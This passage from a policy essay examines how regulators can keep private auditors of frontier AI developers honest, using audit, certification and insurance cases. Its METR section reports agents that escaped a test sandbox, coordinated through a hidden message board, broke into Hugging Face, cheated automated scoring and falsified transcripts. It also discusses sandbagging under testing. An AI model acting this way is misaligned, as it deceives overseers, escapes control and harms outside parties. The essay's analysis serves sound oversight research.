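The threat works only if the regulator acts on what it finds. BF Borgers was an audit firm near Denver with about 50 staff and, according to the NZ Herald, the eighth-largest client list of any American audit firm. Securities Lawyer 101, a law-firm blog, reports that the PCAOB found deficiencies in eight of the nine BF Borgers audits it reviewed in 2019 and in all eleven it reviewed in 2022. One person was responsible for 147 audits, according to Accounting Today's *Trump Media's accounting firm accused of fraud, fined $14M*.

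The SEC did not bar the firm and its owner from auditing public companies until May 2024 (SEC, 2024). By then, the firm's deficient work had affected more than 1,500 filings. Its staff had copied old working papers, changed the dates, and recorded planning meetings that never happened. The firm agreed to pay $12 million and the owner $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

The back-checks had found the problem years earlier, so *b* × *k* was high, but the firm had little to fear until somebody acted. If the regulator withdraws the licence in only half of the cases that its inspectors expose, the verifier needs twice as much to lose to be equally deterred. A firm that expects to be shut down in four years may also collect as many fees as it can before then.

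A regulator might have a better reason to hesitate before closing a frontier AI verifier, which could be hard to replace. BF Borgers had hundreds of clients, but other audit firms could take them on. If only two organisations were qualified to audit frontier developers, closing one would leave the other with a monopoly and perhaps too much work to do well. Verifiers would know this and take the threat of closure less seriously. Smaller sanctions would be easier to carry out, such as barring the lead auditor, banning the firm from taking new clients for a year, or making it repeat the audit at its own expense. Barring individuals also means that someone with a valuable career can't escape the penalty by closing a nearly worthless company.

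### How far a certifier's liability reaches

Letting victims sue a careless verifier is another way to raise *V*. It requires no inspectors, because injured people look for the evidence themselves. The litigation over PIP, a French breast implant maker, may be the longest test of this idea for a private certifier of dangerous products.

PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, to certify that its implants met European rules. From October 2002, PIP used an unauthorised gel in its implants, according to France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023). Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that TÜV made 13 checks at PIP's premises between 1997 and January 2010 and never recorded a breach. France's public medicines agency uncovered the fraud during an inspection in March 2010. By then, PIP had sold nearly a million defective implants, and most of the estimated 400,000 victims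 lived in Latin America.

PIP went into liquidation the same month, so many of the women sought compensation from the certifier, TÜV. A French court convicted PIP's founder of defrauding TÜV as well as deceiving customers. TÜV had not knowingly passed bad implants, so the link that failed, of the four, was detection (*d*) and not truthful reporting (*r*).

A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, and an appeals court cleared it in 2015. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that European law required such certifiers to investigate if they saw signs that a product might break the rules, but gave them no general duty to examine products or business records. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains how the Cour de cassation applied that ruling in October 2018. A TÜV subcontractor had stated that it checked PIP's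 records of raw materials. Further investigation might have revealed that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. The court therefore overturned the 2015 ruling and sent the case back for another hearing.

In a parallel case, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence held TÜV liable and accepted 13,456 women's claims (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021). It rejected another 6,205 because the claimants' documents did not show that they had received the certified model. The court awarded each successful claimant €3,000, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), or about €40 million in total. The Cour de cassation finally confirmed TÜV's liability in May 2023, but it sent several disputes to another court, and thousands of individual medical assessments were still under way.

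German patients had a harder case. Under German law, as summarised by the Court of Justice of the European Union, TÜV could be liable only if it had broken a contractual duty or a law meant to protect the patients. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof (2020), ruled out the contractual route because TÜV's contract with PIP did not extend to the patients. A certifier can therefore face a very different *V* for the same mistake in two neighbouring countries. A legislature that wants verifiers to fear lawsuits should specify to whom they owe a duty of care.

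Delay also weakens liability. The final ruling on TÜV's responsibility came 13 years after the fraud was discovered. At a 10% return, a company facing a $50 million loss in 13 years needs to set aside only about $14 million today.

The French reasoning could discourage thorough audits. TÜV's duty to investigate arose partly from its subcontractor's claim to have checked the purchase records, so a certifier that never opened those records might have been less likely to be held liable. An AI law could list the records a verifier must examine, so that verifiers couldn't reduce their liability by checking less.

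Victims of an AI-assisted attack might struggle to find out which model the attackers used, let alone show that a better audit would have prevented the attack. The women with PIP implants at least knew which product had injured them, even if some could not prove it. A small verifier could also be unable to pay damages, which is the judgment-proof problem. The state could require each verifier to post a bond that it forfeits if its work proves seriously negligent. This would give even a new firm something to lose, though a $50 million bond would keep most specialists out of a market that already has too few of them.

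### Does the state need the expertise it lacks?

Most of these remedies rely on a public body that can recognise poor verification. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the law professor Weil (2026) considers this a basic flaw in proposals for licensed private verifiers. Supporters of these proposals want to delegate oversight because governments do not understand frontier AI well enough to regulate it, yet they rely on the government to revoke the licences of lenient verifiers. To do that well, officials must be able to second-guess technical judgments and withstand pressure from powerful companies. If the government had such officials, Weil argues, much of the reason for hiring private verifiers would disappear.

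Weil is right that back-checks need expertise, but they may need much less of it than full inspections. If a thorough review of one developer takes ten specialists three months, reviewing five developers a year would take 150 specialist-months. Repeating a fifth of that work would take 30 specialist-months, or two to three people working for a year. A government that can't recruit a department of AI experts might manage to recruit three, or borrow them from universities, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

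Some checks need little technical knowledge. Comparing PIP's gel purchases with its implant sales required only the records and simple arithmetic. An official could also check whether the verifier held the test logs that its report cited, and whether the dates matched. But an official who can check only dates will miss a test that the developer ran badly. If missing such tests reduces *k* from 0.5 to 0.1, the loss needed in the opening example rises from $50 million to $250 million. A sampling scheme can therefore use fewer experts, but it can't replace them with officials who lack technical knowledge.

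The state could also pay a second private verifier to do the back-checks. But in a market with three firms, each would soon be checking the others, and they might agree to be lenient. American audit firms reviewed each other before 2002, and Gipper and colleagues found that investors trusted accounts more after public inspections replaced that system.

Fathom, which supports licensed verifiers, favours revoking a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". Officials need less expertise to judge verifiers by results, since they can see that a certified model has caused harm without knowing how to test one. This could work for common failures, such as security breaches. But for catastrophes, the regulator would learn that a verifier was careless only after the event the audit was supposed to prevent.

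Weil's point about independence seems harder to answer than the point about expertise. A small team of back-checkers would still face the political pressure that Kramer suspects at the PCAOB, which has far more money and a longer history than any AI regulator.

### Insurers as verifiers

Weil would instead require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer loses money on claims if it sets the premium too low and loses the client if it sets the premium too high, so it has reason to assess the developer accurately, monitor it during the policy, and require it to fix problems as a condition of cover. The insurer could hire the same specialists a licensed verifier would. In the honesty condition, the insurer's own claims payments replace *V*, and no official has to expose a false report before the insurer loses money.

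Underwriters Laboratories, the American company that tests electrical goods, began this way. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they paid when faulty wiring burned down a building. Manufacturers pay for the tests today, and Weil argues that this works because the people who buy a toaster are also the people it might electrocute, so they insist on real tests. However, people harmed by an AI model often never bought anything from its developer.

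Under Weil's plan, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. It would not have to judge which models are safe, but without some view of the risks it would have little basis for deciding whether a developer needs $1 billion of cover or $50 billion, or how much capital an insurer must hold against a new kind of loss.

Very large losses are a more serious problem. Suppose an insurer has $5 billion to pay claims, and a developer's model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $500 billion in harm. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the insurer can lose at most $5 billion, so its expected loss is only $5 million a year. A precaution that halves the risk for $20 million a year would save society an average of $250 million a year but save the insurer only $2.5 million, so the insurer would not demand it. But if the risk were a one-in-twenty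 chance of a $100 million security breach, the insurer's premium would reflect the full expected loss.

Weil accepts this limit and says that, for extreme catastrophes, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil therefore proposes public oversight of those risks, a duty for insurers to disclose their assessments, and liability for false ones. Weil also suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the damages from a catastrophe that any of them causes, as American nuclear operators do under the Price-Anderson Act. More money would then be at stake in each judgment, and developers would have a reason to watch one another.

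Weil also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and closer monitoring of AI agents, reduce the chance of a catastrophe too. This is plausible for a model that escapes its test environment, since the same failure could cause a small loss or an enormous one. It is less convincing for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because those tests cost money and prevent few ordinary claims. They are also a central part of many safety frameworks.

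Insurers may not reduce ordinary losses as reliably as Weil expects either. An insured company has less reason to be careful because the insurer pays for its accidents, an effect economists call moral hazard. Insurance therefore improves safety only if the insurer's inspections and conditions more than offset this effect. In an article condensed by the Cato Institute, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that insurers can often take over work from regulators because insurers have better information and a financial reason to use it.

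The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue that insurers mostly limit the extra losses that insurance itself creates, and seldom make policyholders safer than they would have been without it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists failures that such sceptics point to. Insurers have charged too little to win customers, and have encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. Hiding information would be particularly damaging for an AI audit. If a developer's internal memo about a dangerous test result could later cause the insurer to lose a lawsuit, the insurer has a reason to advise against writing it.

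PIP also had an insurer, Allianz, which covered the company from 2005 to 2010, when the fraud was already under way, and did not stop it. Allianz later tried to cancel the policy because PIP had lied about the gel, as Le Quotidien du Médecin reports, but the courts held it to the contract. The policy covered only operations in France and Monaco, so it offered nothing to most of the victims. This is an imperfect test of Weil's idea, since Allianz said the authorities had forced it to insure PIP. But mandatory insurance for AI would also raise the question of what happens to a developer that no insurer wants to cover. If the state forces an insurer to accept the developer, the insurer can no longer demand safer conduct by threatening to refuse cover.

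Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks insurance could reduce catastrophic risks from AI if legislators design the market carefully. Trout proposes a narrow requirement for catastrophic cover, ideally from a single mutual. Developers would own this insurer as its policyholders, and each would help pay for the others' disasters. Trout would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because a developer with a captive would be paying itself. Weil relies on competition to produce accurate premiums, while Trout fears that competing insurers would underprice the risk. The Chilean evidence on inspection stations somewhat supports Trout's worry, although those stations did not have to pay for the harm they allowed.

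Even a well-designed insurer would do a different job from the Illinois auditor. It would estimate how much a developer is likely to cost it, so it could charge more for a weak framework even if the developer followed it perfectly. But it might ignore a broken promise that had little effect on expected claims, and it would have no reason to voluntarily report a violation to the Attorney General if a public case would invite lawsuits that it had to pay for. A state that wanted to enforce frameworks through insurers would have to require them to report violations and find a way to check that they did.

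## What an outside verifier can find inside a frontier developer

Even a verifier with every reason to be honest can report only what it finds. Its chance of finding a violation, the *d* in the chain from audit to sanction, depends on what it is allowed to see and on whether the developer has made commitments specific enough to check.

### The evidence each question needs

Suppose a developer has promised that, before releasing any new model, it will test whether the model can help someone make biological weapons. To check whether it kept this promise, a verifier needs dated test logs, the release checklist and a record of who approved the release. Staff don't always follow written procedures, so the verifier should also interview the people who ran the tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors also rerun a sample of the developer's tests, which can reveal that the developer reported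 only its most favourable results.

To judge whether the framework is good enough, the verifier needs other evidence: the reasoning behind the danger thresholds, records of past incidents, and any safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough). It also needs to know how the company uses its computers, or it could overlook a large model that only the staff use.

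To find out whether a model is dangerous, the verifier needs access to the model and the freedom to design its own tests. The public version is not enough, because its safeguards may block answers to dangerous questions and so hide what the model could do for someone who got around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to have versions with few safeguards and, for deeper audits, the ability to train the model further. A model may also perform below its real ability when tested, which researchers call sandbagging, and access to its internal workings makes this easier to investigate. The developer must not see the verifier's tests in advance, because it could train the model to pass them.

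Developers have good reasons to protect much of this material. Auditors can work on the developer's premises or on its secured computers, as they do before some company mergers. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that lets a tester and a developer work together without revealing their secrets to each other, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

### When the developer selects the evidence

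Suppose a developer has 1,000 test logs, five of which reveal a violation, and the verifier has time to read 100. If the verifier picks the logs at random, it has about a 41% chance of reading at least one of the five. If the developer picks them and knows where the problems are, it can reduce that chance to zero by leaving those five out. For a 90% chance with random picks, the verifier would have to read about 370 logs. It would also need a complete list of logs to pick from, which the developer usually writes.

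Selected evidence can mislead even if nobody intends it to. An audit may correctly find that a company's main product is well protected, while a more dangerous version runs inside the company with fewer safeguards. The company may relax a filter a week after the test. Or it may guard its public service carefully but store the model on a poorly secured server, where a thief could take it and run it without safeguards. In each case, the auditor would be wrong to draw a conclusion about the whole company from a part that doesn't represent it, a mistake Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error.

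A verifier can look for missing evidence by comparing records that ought to agree. If a developer's computers did far more work than its declared training runs required, the developer may have trained an undisclosed model. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. The refusal would then appear in the report as a problem, so the developer would gain less by hiding a bad record.

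### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can both conclude that a developer has broken no promises, yet one conclusion can deserve much more trust than the other. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much an auditor could have missed. A level describes confidence in the audit's conclusion, not the developer's safety, so a high-level audit could still show that the developer's safeguards are poor.

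| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Part of the model's internals; samples of logs; decision records; interviews | Careless work; selective reporting of test results; broken procedures in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
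| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties; compromised monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

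An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on what the company says. It might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself, so it could confirm that the company followed its own release procedure for a particular model. Most promises in a safety framework are about procedures like this, so an annual compliance audit probably needs to reach AAL-2 to be of much use.

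Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they wrote that AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought the two highest levels might be possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, but money shouldn't be the main obstacle to AAL-2. A $1 million audit would be less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for even the smallest developer subject to the Illinois audit duty.

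Deliberate deception is a harder problem. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits in general have a weak record of detecting fraud. They conclude that an audit regime must either disclose which kinds of deception it does not cover, or give auditors unusually deep access and punish misrepresentation severely.

This warning matters for deterrence because a developer that weighs the gain from a violation against the likely penalty will probably also think about how to hide the violation. The relevant *d* is the chance of finding a hidden violation, which is lower than the chance of finding a careless one. In the earlier example, auditors found half of all violations, and the penalty had to be about 33 times the gain. If they find only one in ten hidden violations and nothing else changes, the penalty has to be about 167 times the gain.

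However, hiding a violation is also risky. It usually involves more people, any of whom might talk, and a false statement to an auditor can be a separate offence. Some developers would therefore risk skipping a test but not forging the log to hide it.

### Promises too vague to break

Access can't make up for vague promises. If a developer has promised only to "consider" pausing development, *d* is close to zero no matter how much an auditor sees.

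The detailed scores from Stelling and colleagues show where companies' commitments are weakest. They scored each of the twelve companies on 65 criteria in four areas, for a total of 780 scores. They published the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for every score, so a company can point to the exact judgment it disputes.

A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%.

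| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks, such as safeguards and security | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis of risks, including thresholds | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow methods from other industries. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. That probably makes an outside auditor's work harder, since nobody inside has been checking the records. In risk analysis, even the best commitments add up to only 39%, perhaps because the methods don't exist yet.

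Risk analysis also contains some of the most important promises. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Several judged their own risks relative to competitors' risks, so if every company became less careful, none would have broken its promise. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

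Vagueness also affects which rules a developer chooses to break. Suppose three in ten of its commitments are definite and the rest are vague, and an auditor finds half of the breaches of the definite ones but none of the breaches of the vague ones. If the developer broke its commitments at random, the auditor would find about 15% of all breaches. But a developer looking for a safe way to save time would break a vague commitment, and the auditor would find nothing.

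A framework loses points for leaving a subject out as well as for being vague about it, so the scores don't directly measure how much an auditor could check. Cohere's score of 8%, the lowest, doesn't mean that an auditor could check only 8% of what Cohere promised. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks as they stood in 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, so its score of 34%, the highest, doesn't apply to the current version.

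### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

The most detailed example so far of outsiders examining a frontier developer's internal records followed an accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The models worked as agents that could run commands and use tools on their own. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

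OpenAI then let two METR employees and one Redwood Research researcher study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the findings and the terms of the work. Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to make so much detail public.

The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the models had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. The scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were. None of the questions covered whether OpenAI had followed its safety framework, so the inquiry was not a compliance audit and a state lawyer could not use it as one. It does show how outside investigators fare when they work with a developer's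 records.

The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from accessing that model too.

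About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate by leaving messages in a system meant for installing software, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most seemed to be looking for information about how ExploitGym would score them, to cheat on tasks they had judged impossible. The researchers searched the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, but none of them did.

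Some agents had also falsified the evidence. About 7% of the transcripts showed a different command from the one the computer had run, or a false result. The cases METR found were small experiments meant to help the agents fool the automatic scoring, but METR could not rule out having missed larger ones. Brundage and colleagues designed their levels mainly around the risk that a company deceives its auditor, but here the models had altered the records even though the company was cooperating. An auditor may therefore need copies of the logs that the models cannot access.

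#### A sample that held 30% of the activity

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete the transcripts were, the researchers took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

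OpenAI then invited the researchers back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simpler and broader search. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had produced them. They learned only on this third visit that agents had falsified parts of the transcripts.

There is no sign that OpenAI chose the first set to mislead. Searching for signs of intrusion is a sensible way to find an attack, but it can't show how much of the attack it missed. The original plan was a single two-day visit. Had the researchers stopped there, they would have missed most of the activity, though their first draft warned that the data might be incomplete. The tracing check needs no special technology, so a law could require auditors to run a similar check whenever a developer selects the records.

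#### What it cost and who did the reading

METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) raises this as a concern about independence. The amount covers only the computing, not salaries, for six days of work on seven questions, yet it falls within the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a whole AAL-1 audit. Audits that involve reading the logs of thousands of agents could therefore cost much more than the early estimates, although few audits will involve an incident this large, and OpenAI may have spent less than $400,000 to supply the service.

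The researchers needed so much computing because many transcripts were too long for a person to read, so they had AI agents read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. These assistants made mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR noticed no case of the model deliberately misleading the researchers but could not rule it out. But without AI, the researchers could not have done the work in the time they had.

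A verifier could reduce this risk by having a different developer's model repeat part of the analysis. The verifier would have to run that model on the audited developer's premises, since no company will want to send its internal logs to a competitor. People could also read a random sample of the original records in full.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR states that, except where the report says so, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. It also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting decisions. That affects *r*, the chance of a truthful report, more than *d*. A reader commenting on the forum version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted investigators to have the same access as the National Transportation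 Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, and suggested that a law might have to require such access after serious incidents.

#### Warnings in the company's own records

OpenAI had evidence of the problem weeks before the attack. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 5, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software system the agents were using to communicate. OpenAI shut that system down, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on July 7, but the agents had a new message board the next day.

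The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion.

Nobody had put together the evidence in the security alerts from May to July, but a verifier who read them would have had a good chance of seeing the pattern. The attack came only about six weeks after the first observation, so an annual audit would probably have been too late to prevent it. Late detection can still deter a developer, since the penalty can follow months afterwards, but preventing the harm requires someone to look while it is developing. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend extra reviews after serious incidents and continuous monitoring of the systems that change fastest.

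### Employees, victims and reporters

Companies in other industries have had compulsory audits for decades, so researchers can study how often auditors are the ones who uncover serious wrongdoing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the fraud.

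Employees revealed 17% of the frauds, the media 13%, and regulators outside the financial markets another 13%. Auditors revealed 10% and the SEC 7%. Dyck and colleagues say this is partly because employees and industry regulators come across evidence in their normal work, whereas a financial regulator has to look for it.

These percentages describe only the frauds that somebody revealed. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many stay hidden by using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Its former clients suddenly came under much closer scrutiny, which exposed frauds that had begun earlier. Suppose this scrutiny exposes fraud at 3% of Andersen's former clients, while fraud comes to light at 1% of similar companies with other auditors. If both groups cheated equally often, ordinary detection catches at most a third of frauds, and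 fewer if the extra scrutiny missed some too.

Their estimate is close to one third, but ranges from 29% to 52% depending on how one measures fraud. They also estimate that, on average, 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud each year.

The two studies can be combined into a rough estimate. If a third of frauds come to light and auditors reveal a tenth of those, auditors reveal about 3% of all frauds, and employees about 6%. This probably understates the value of audits, which also deter some frauds and may get others corrected without publicity. Fraud is also harder to find than a missed deadline. For deliberate concealment, though, the figures support the warning by Brundage and colleagues.

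Auditors can do better when the rules require more of them. The share of revealed frauds that auditors uncovered rose from 6% to 24% after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, when a new auditing standard gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud. Fear may also have contributed, since Arthur Andersen had just collapsed. A law on AI audits could require auditors to look for signs of deception and not just check the documents they receive.

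#### What would bring employees forward

Of the employees who revealed a fraud and whose names became public, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly as a result. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the legal protection Congress introduced in 2002 led more employees to come forward.

Financial rewards seem to have worked better. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports a fraud against the American government can receive between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. These rewards are most often available in healthcare because the government pays for so much of it. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with only 14% in all other industries. Successful claimants in the study received $46.7 million on average.

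The Illinois law's protection from retaliation may therefore not be enough. Adding a reward would help only if the penalties were large. A 15% to 30% share of a $1 million fine would give an employee $150,000 to $300,000, which is little compensation for losing a career at a leading AI company.

Even a modest flow of reports from employees could matter more than a better audit. Suppose, as before, that an auditor finds one in ten hidden violations and truthfully reports three in ten of those, so the state learns of 3%. If there is also an independent one-in-ten chance that an employee tells the state, it learns of about 13%. If the state still acts on one report in five, the penalty needed to deter a violation falls from 167 times the gain to about 39 times. Employees can also raise *d* by telling the auditor where to look, which is a good reason to let auditors interview staff without managers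 present.

But employees can report only what they notice and understand. At OpenAI, some staff saw parts of what the agents were doing, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp how significant it was. A legal duty to report serious incidents has the same weakness, because it takes effect only once someone at the company recognizes an incident as serious. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies systematically log all such misbehavior and let independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the company's investigation.

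Auditors could check the official reports against a systematic log of internal alerts. They could draw a random sample from the log and ask whether the company should have reported any of those alerts to the state. The sample would have to include alerts that staff had decided not to pursue, like the one at OpenAI on June 27.

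## How regulators with few inspectors get compliance

Many environmental agencies rarely inspect and seldom fine, yet most of the companies they regulate seem to comply. The economist Winston Harrington drew attention to this in 1988. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) audited factories fairly rarely and usually responded to a violation with a letter ordering the factory to comply. *The Role of Warnings in Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2003) reports a general belief that most firms nevertheless complied much of the time.

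The expected penalty was small compared with the cost of complying, so the deterrence calculation predicts that factories would not comply. If they comply anyway, a state with few lawyers and small fines might have more influence over AI developers than that calculation suggests.

Some of the reported compliance may not be real, since an agency that rarely inspects can't know how many factories comply. Gujarat's false audit reports show how wrong official records can be. Some firms also comply because their managers are honest or want a good environmental reputation. But Harrington offered an explanation that applies even to firms that care only about money.

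### A trusted group and a watched group

Suppose an agency divides factories into a trusted group, which it rarely inspects, and a watched group, which it inspects often and fines heavily for violations. A trusted factory caught breaking the rules pays a small fine and moves to the watched group. It can return only after passing an inspection, and the agency may make it wait longer. A trusted factory that breaks the rules therefore risks closer inspection and heavier fines later, as well as the small fine.

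Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested Harrington's model in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*.

| | Trusted group | Watched group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each year | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | $50 | $300 |
| Average fine for violating all year | $10 | $150 |
| How a factory leaves the group | An inspection finds a violation | An inspection finds compliance (return in nine cases out of ten) |

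Complying costs the factory $200 a year. That is more than the average fine in either group, so a factory that looked only one year ahead would always violate.

Suppose the factory also cares about later years and counts each dollar it will pay next year as 90 cents today. In the watched group, complying costs $50 more this year than violating, but it gives the factory a 45% chance of moving back to the trusted group, because inspectors come half the time and nine in ten clean inspections lead to a return. The factory's future costs total about $880 if it starts the year in the watched group and about $600 if it starts in the trusted group. Starting next year in the trusted group therefore saves it $280, or about $250 in today's money. A 45% chance of saving $250 is worth about $110, which is more than the extra $50, so the factory complies while it is watched.

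Once a firm is back in the trusted group, it stops complying. The small fine and the risk of returning to the watched group cost it only about $60 a year on average, much less than the $200 it saves by not complying.

Over many years, this factory complies about 31% of the time, and inspectors visit it in about 29% of years. If the agency spread the same number of visits evenly and always charged its highest fine, the fine would average $88 a year and the factory would never comply. Economists call the extra compliance from using two groups enforcement leverage.

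The agency has to give the factory a realistic chance of leaving the watched group. If only one in ten clean inspections led to a return, the factory would violate in both groups. Compliance also depends on its cost. With the original numbers, a factory that could comply for less than $10 a year would always do so. One with costs of up to about $350 would comply only while in the watched group, and one with higher costs never would.

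The scheme's weakness is that the trusted factories are the ones breaking the rule. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, shows that leverage doesn't help an agency that wants full compliance. A factory that always complies pays $200 a year in either group, so moving to the watched group is no threat to it. To make it comply while trusted, the agency needs an expected fine of at least $200 in the trusted group, as in the simple calculation.

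This result assumes that closer scrutiny costs a complying factory nothing. In practice, inspections take up managers' time and can interrupt production. If being watched cost the factory in the example $535 or more a year on top of the $200, the threat of losing its trusted status would make it comply all the time. An agency that wants full compliance therefore has a reason to make being in the watched group burdensome, even for firms that comply while they are in it.

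#### How well the model holds up

Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students make 61 compliance decisions each, with real money at stake. In the case just described, the model predicts that students would never comply in the trusted group and always comply in the watched one. They complied 11% of the time when trusted and 63% when watched. They also violated more often when complying cost more or when it was harder to return to the trusted group, though these changes were less sharp than predicted. The researchers think people choose the more profitable option more often, but not every time. A company with a legal department might follow the model more closely than a student does.

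Studies of real firms are less conclusive because researchers don't know what firms do when inspectors are absent. Cason and Gangadharan cite Helland's finding that American paper mills caught in a violation faced more frequent inspections for three to six months. Eckert found that inspections of Canadian petroleum storage sites deterred later violations, but only slightly.

Harrington's model also assumes that all firms are identical and that the agency knows what compliance costs them. *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (Raymond, 1999) shows that the result doesn't always hold without those assumptions. Greenberg proposed a third group, for habitual offenders, that no firm can ever leave. The threat of being put there greatly reduces violations if inspectors are always right, but Cason and Gangadharan point out that every firm eventually ends up there if inspectors sometimes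 accuse firms that complied. An AI auditor might well be wrong about whether a developer tested a model thoroughly, so no developer should permanently lose its good standing over one finding.

Heyes and Rickman (1999) offer another explanation for Harrington's puzzle in *Regulatory Dealing*. They suggest that an agency may tolerate violations in some areas in return for better compliance in others. An attorney general might similarly overlook a late report if the developer agreed to improve its security. Such a bargain could be sensible, but outsiders would find it hard to distinguish from neglect.

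### Escalating penalties under the Clean Air Act

The EPA uses a version of the two groups to enforce the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution. It can label a plant a high priority violator for serious or repeated violations. The plant then faces more inspections, higher fines and fixed deadlines until it resolves all outstanding violations.

In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated the effects of this escalation. Their 2018 working paper describes a Texas oil refinery that went through the whole process. In 2011, someone there closed a valve that should have stayed open, and the leak released benzene and other pollutants. The refinery became a high priority violator. The next year it had a smaller release, of a kind it had also had before the leak, and was fined twice as much as it would otherwise have been. It then made two investments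 in pollution control and returned to normal treatment in 2013.

The working paper covers about 108,000 plants between 2007 and 2013. Scrutiny rose steeply with a plant's status:

| Status | Chance of inspection per quarter | Average fine per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 |

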